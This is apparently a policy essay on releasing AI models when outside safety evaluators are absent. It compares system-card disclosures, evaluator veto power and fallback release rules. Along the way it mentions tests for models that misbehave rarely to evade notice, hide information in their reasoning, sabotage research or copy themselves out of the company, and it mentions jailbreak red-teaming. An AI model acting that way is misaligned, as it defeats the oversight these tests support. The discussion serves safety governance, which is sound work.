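Testing after release is already a common addition to earlier tests. UK AISI evaluates models before and after launch, a minister said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. Outside experts attacked GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to miclchen, and OpenAI launched the model during that period, on May 13. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

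A late test can still lead to a fix if the developer controls the model, but it can't undo harm that users have already caused. The test may also be delayed, because a developer has less reason to hurry once the model is earning money. ENISA waited five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview before it could test a Mythos model. A developer that plans to test after release should set a date before launch and say what it will do if the test hasn't happened by then.

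### Saying what was not tested

A company that launches as planned can at least tell users that no outside evaluator has tested the release. Some system cards disclose this, but they vary widely in precision.

| Developer and model | What was missing | How the card words it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | A reliable result from an in-house test of whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice | Poor elicitation "undermines our confidence in the value of the results" |
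| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI's check of the final cyber safeguards | The institute "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Assurance that UK AISI had found all the important jailbreaks | The institute "expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks" |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | The names of the outside testers, in the section on external testing | "various external groups, including government organizations" |

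The Opus 4.6 wording is the most useful of the four, although it concerns one of Anthropic's own tests, because the card says that the test failed and that the company had no alternative ready. The GPT-5.5 card is precise about what UK AISI could not verify, but attributes the problem to "a configuration issue in the version provided" without explaining what went wrong. The description of Mythos Preview's testers is the least useful, because it is too vague for a reader to tell whether one of the usual evaluators was absent.

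Opus 4.6 also lacked a verdict from Apollo Research, which could not learn enough in the time available. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post about the card, objects that Anthropic treated this as a minor procedural matter when it should have been cause for alarm. Anthropic did publish Apollo's statement, which is more than some developers would have done. But a disclosure is much more useful if it also explains what the company did differently because the test was missing.

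Developers sometimes release a model without a system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, but published a card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had tested Pro's safety. OpenAI may have run tests it didn't publish. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI did explain its reasoning. It treated the standard model's results as strong proxies for those of the Pro version, which is the same model using more computing power to answer, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter.

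The British parliamentarians who criticised Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 asked the company to name the government agencies and outside organisations that test each model and to give the exact timelines, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). If developers did this for every model, readers would notice when an evaluator was missing.

### Which facts should decide

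The right choice depends partly on how the new model compares with one that outsiders have tested. A good result for a strong model is some evidence that a weaker one is safe too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not produce the most serious kind of exploit against well-protected software, and applied that conclusion to the smaller Terra and Luna models. A good result for a weaker model doesn't show that a stronger one is safe, which is why the case of GPT-5.4 Pro is worrying. Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in capability. Shah reported that UK AISI found a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview outperformed the one it had tested a month earlier.

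A developer also can't learn much about how a model behaves by comparing its abilities with those of other models. Claude Sonnet 5 did not extend what Anthropic's models could do, yet Anthropic rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. For a smaller model, skipping a capability test is therefore safer than skipping a test of its tendency to misbehave.

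The right precautions also depend on which risk went untested. Vetting and filters work against people who want to misuse a model. If nobody outside has tested whether the model might sabotage work or exceed its instructions, the developer should limit what the model can do without approval and monitor it closely. A smaller release still helps somewhat, since Anthropic noted that making Fable 5 generally available had created new ways for misalignment to cause harm. Untested biology risks call for more caution than untested cybersecurity risks, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released.

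A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If a test found a danger after the weights were released, the developer could only warn the public. A developer with a substantially more capable model therefore has to wait or find another evaluator before releasing the weights, though it could offer the model through its own servers in the meantime.

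If employees are already using a model, holding back its public release does not reduce the risks inside the company. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on February 24, six weeks before announcing it. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time. An outside test just before the April release would have come too late to prevent any harm inside the company during those six weeks.

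Internal use produces evidence about how a model behaves. Anthropic said its case that Mythos 5.1 was well aligned was somewhat weaker than its case for Mythos 5, partly because staff had used the newer model less. OpenAI relied partly on evidence from internal use when it judged that GPT-5.5 was unlikely to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. But using a model this way exposes the company to the risk it wants to measure. A developer without an outside test should therefore restrict the model's access to sensitive systems while staff gather this evidence.

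### Would an absent evaluator hold a veto?

The argument for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. A few weeks of lost sales do far less harm than a catastrophe, and a company eager to launch is a poor judge of how likely one is. A developer that faces no consequences for a missing test also has less incentive to arrange one. It can offer evaluators poor terms or late access and then report that testing was unavailable.

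The objection to a strict rule is that it gives too much power to whoever can prevent the test. Suppose Anthropic had promised never to release a model without UK AISI's approval. When the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, the White House could have stopped a launch without finding anything wrong with the model. A private evaluator could also delay a launch by running out of staff or holding out for better terms.

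Critics saw a similar danger in the staggered launch of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI gave the government the names of prospective customers and received feedback. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

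The objection that required outside testing gives an evaluator a veto is decisive against a rule that names one evaluator and sets no deadline. It is much weaker against a rule that accepts any qualified evaluator and, if none is available, limits the release to vetted users instead of banning it. Under that rule, a lack of evaluators could delay only general access. A government could still pressure every evaluator in its own country, so the developer also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on an evaluator.

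### Arrangements made in advance

Most of these problems are easier to solve before a model exists. OpenAI says it supports a diverse group of organisations that can evaluate its models regularly. A standing contract would turn that aim into an obligation by specifying the number of testing days, the kind of access and the notice an evaluator must give before withdrawing.

For each serious risk, the developer could also pay a second evaluator to stay on standby, preferably one in another country. The evaluator could practise on public models, so that in an emergency it would need only credentials and a few days of set-up. However, evaluators are scarce, so keeping one in reserve may leave another developer without a tester.

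Testing early checkpoints would also help. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. Some results from an early version carry over to the final model better than others. Anthropic used a snapshot from before the end of training to test whether Opus 4.6 hid information in its written reasoning, because the test took many resources and a snapshot was easier to use. It expected similar results from the released model, because any such behavior would probably develop gradually. Testing a snapshot would be more likely to miss a sudden gain in hacking ability.

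Finally, a developer can decide what a missing test will mean before it knows which model will be affected or how much money is at stake. Its rule might look like this:

| Situation | Default when the outside test is missing | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, clearly less capable than one outsiders have tested | Release as planned, name the missing test and set a date for it | No restriction, unless the company's own tests find worse behaviour |
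| Closed model, more capable, with misuse untested | Release to vetted users, or to everyone with risky requests sent to an older model | An outside test of the ability or the safeguards |
| Closed model, more capable, with misalignment untested | Few users, limited permissions and close monitoring, including inside the company | An outside test, or an outside review of the monitoring and internal use |
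| Downloadable model, more capable | Withhold the weights | An outside test that includes versions with the refusals trained away |

The rule for closed models also needs a time limit, or a restriction could last forever if no evaluator is available. For example, if none of the evaluators on the developer's list could start within 20 business days, a board committee could review the restriction and publish its reasons for keeping or lifting it. Executives responsible for the launch should have no vote. For downloadable weights, the restriction should have no time limit, because the committee could not undo a mistaken release.
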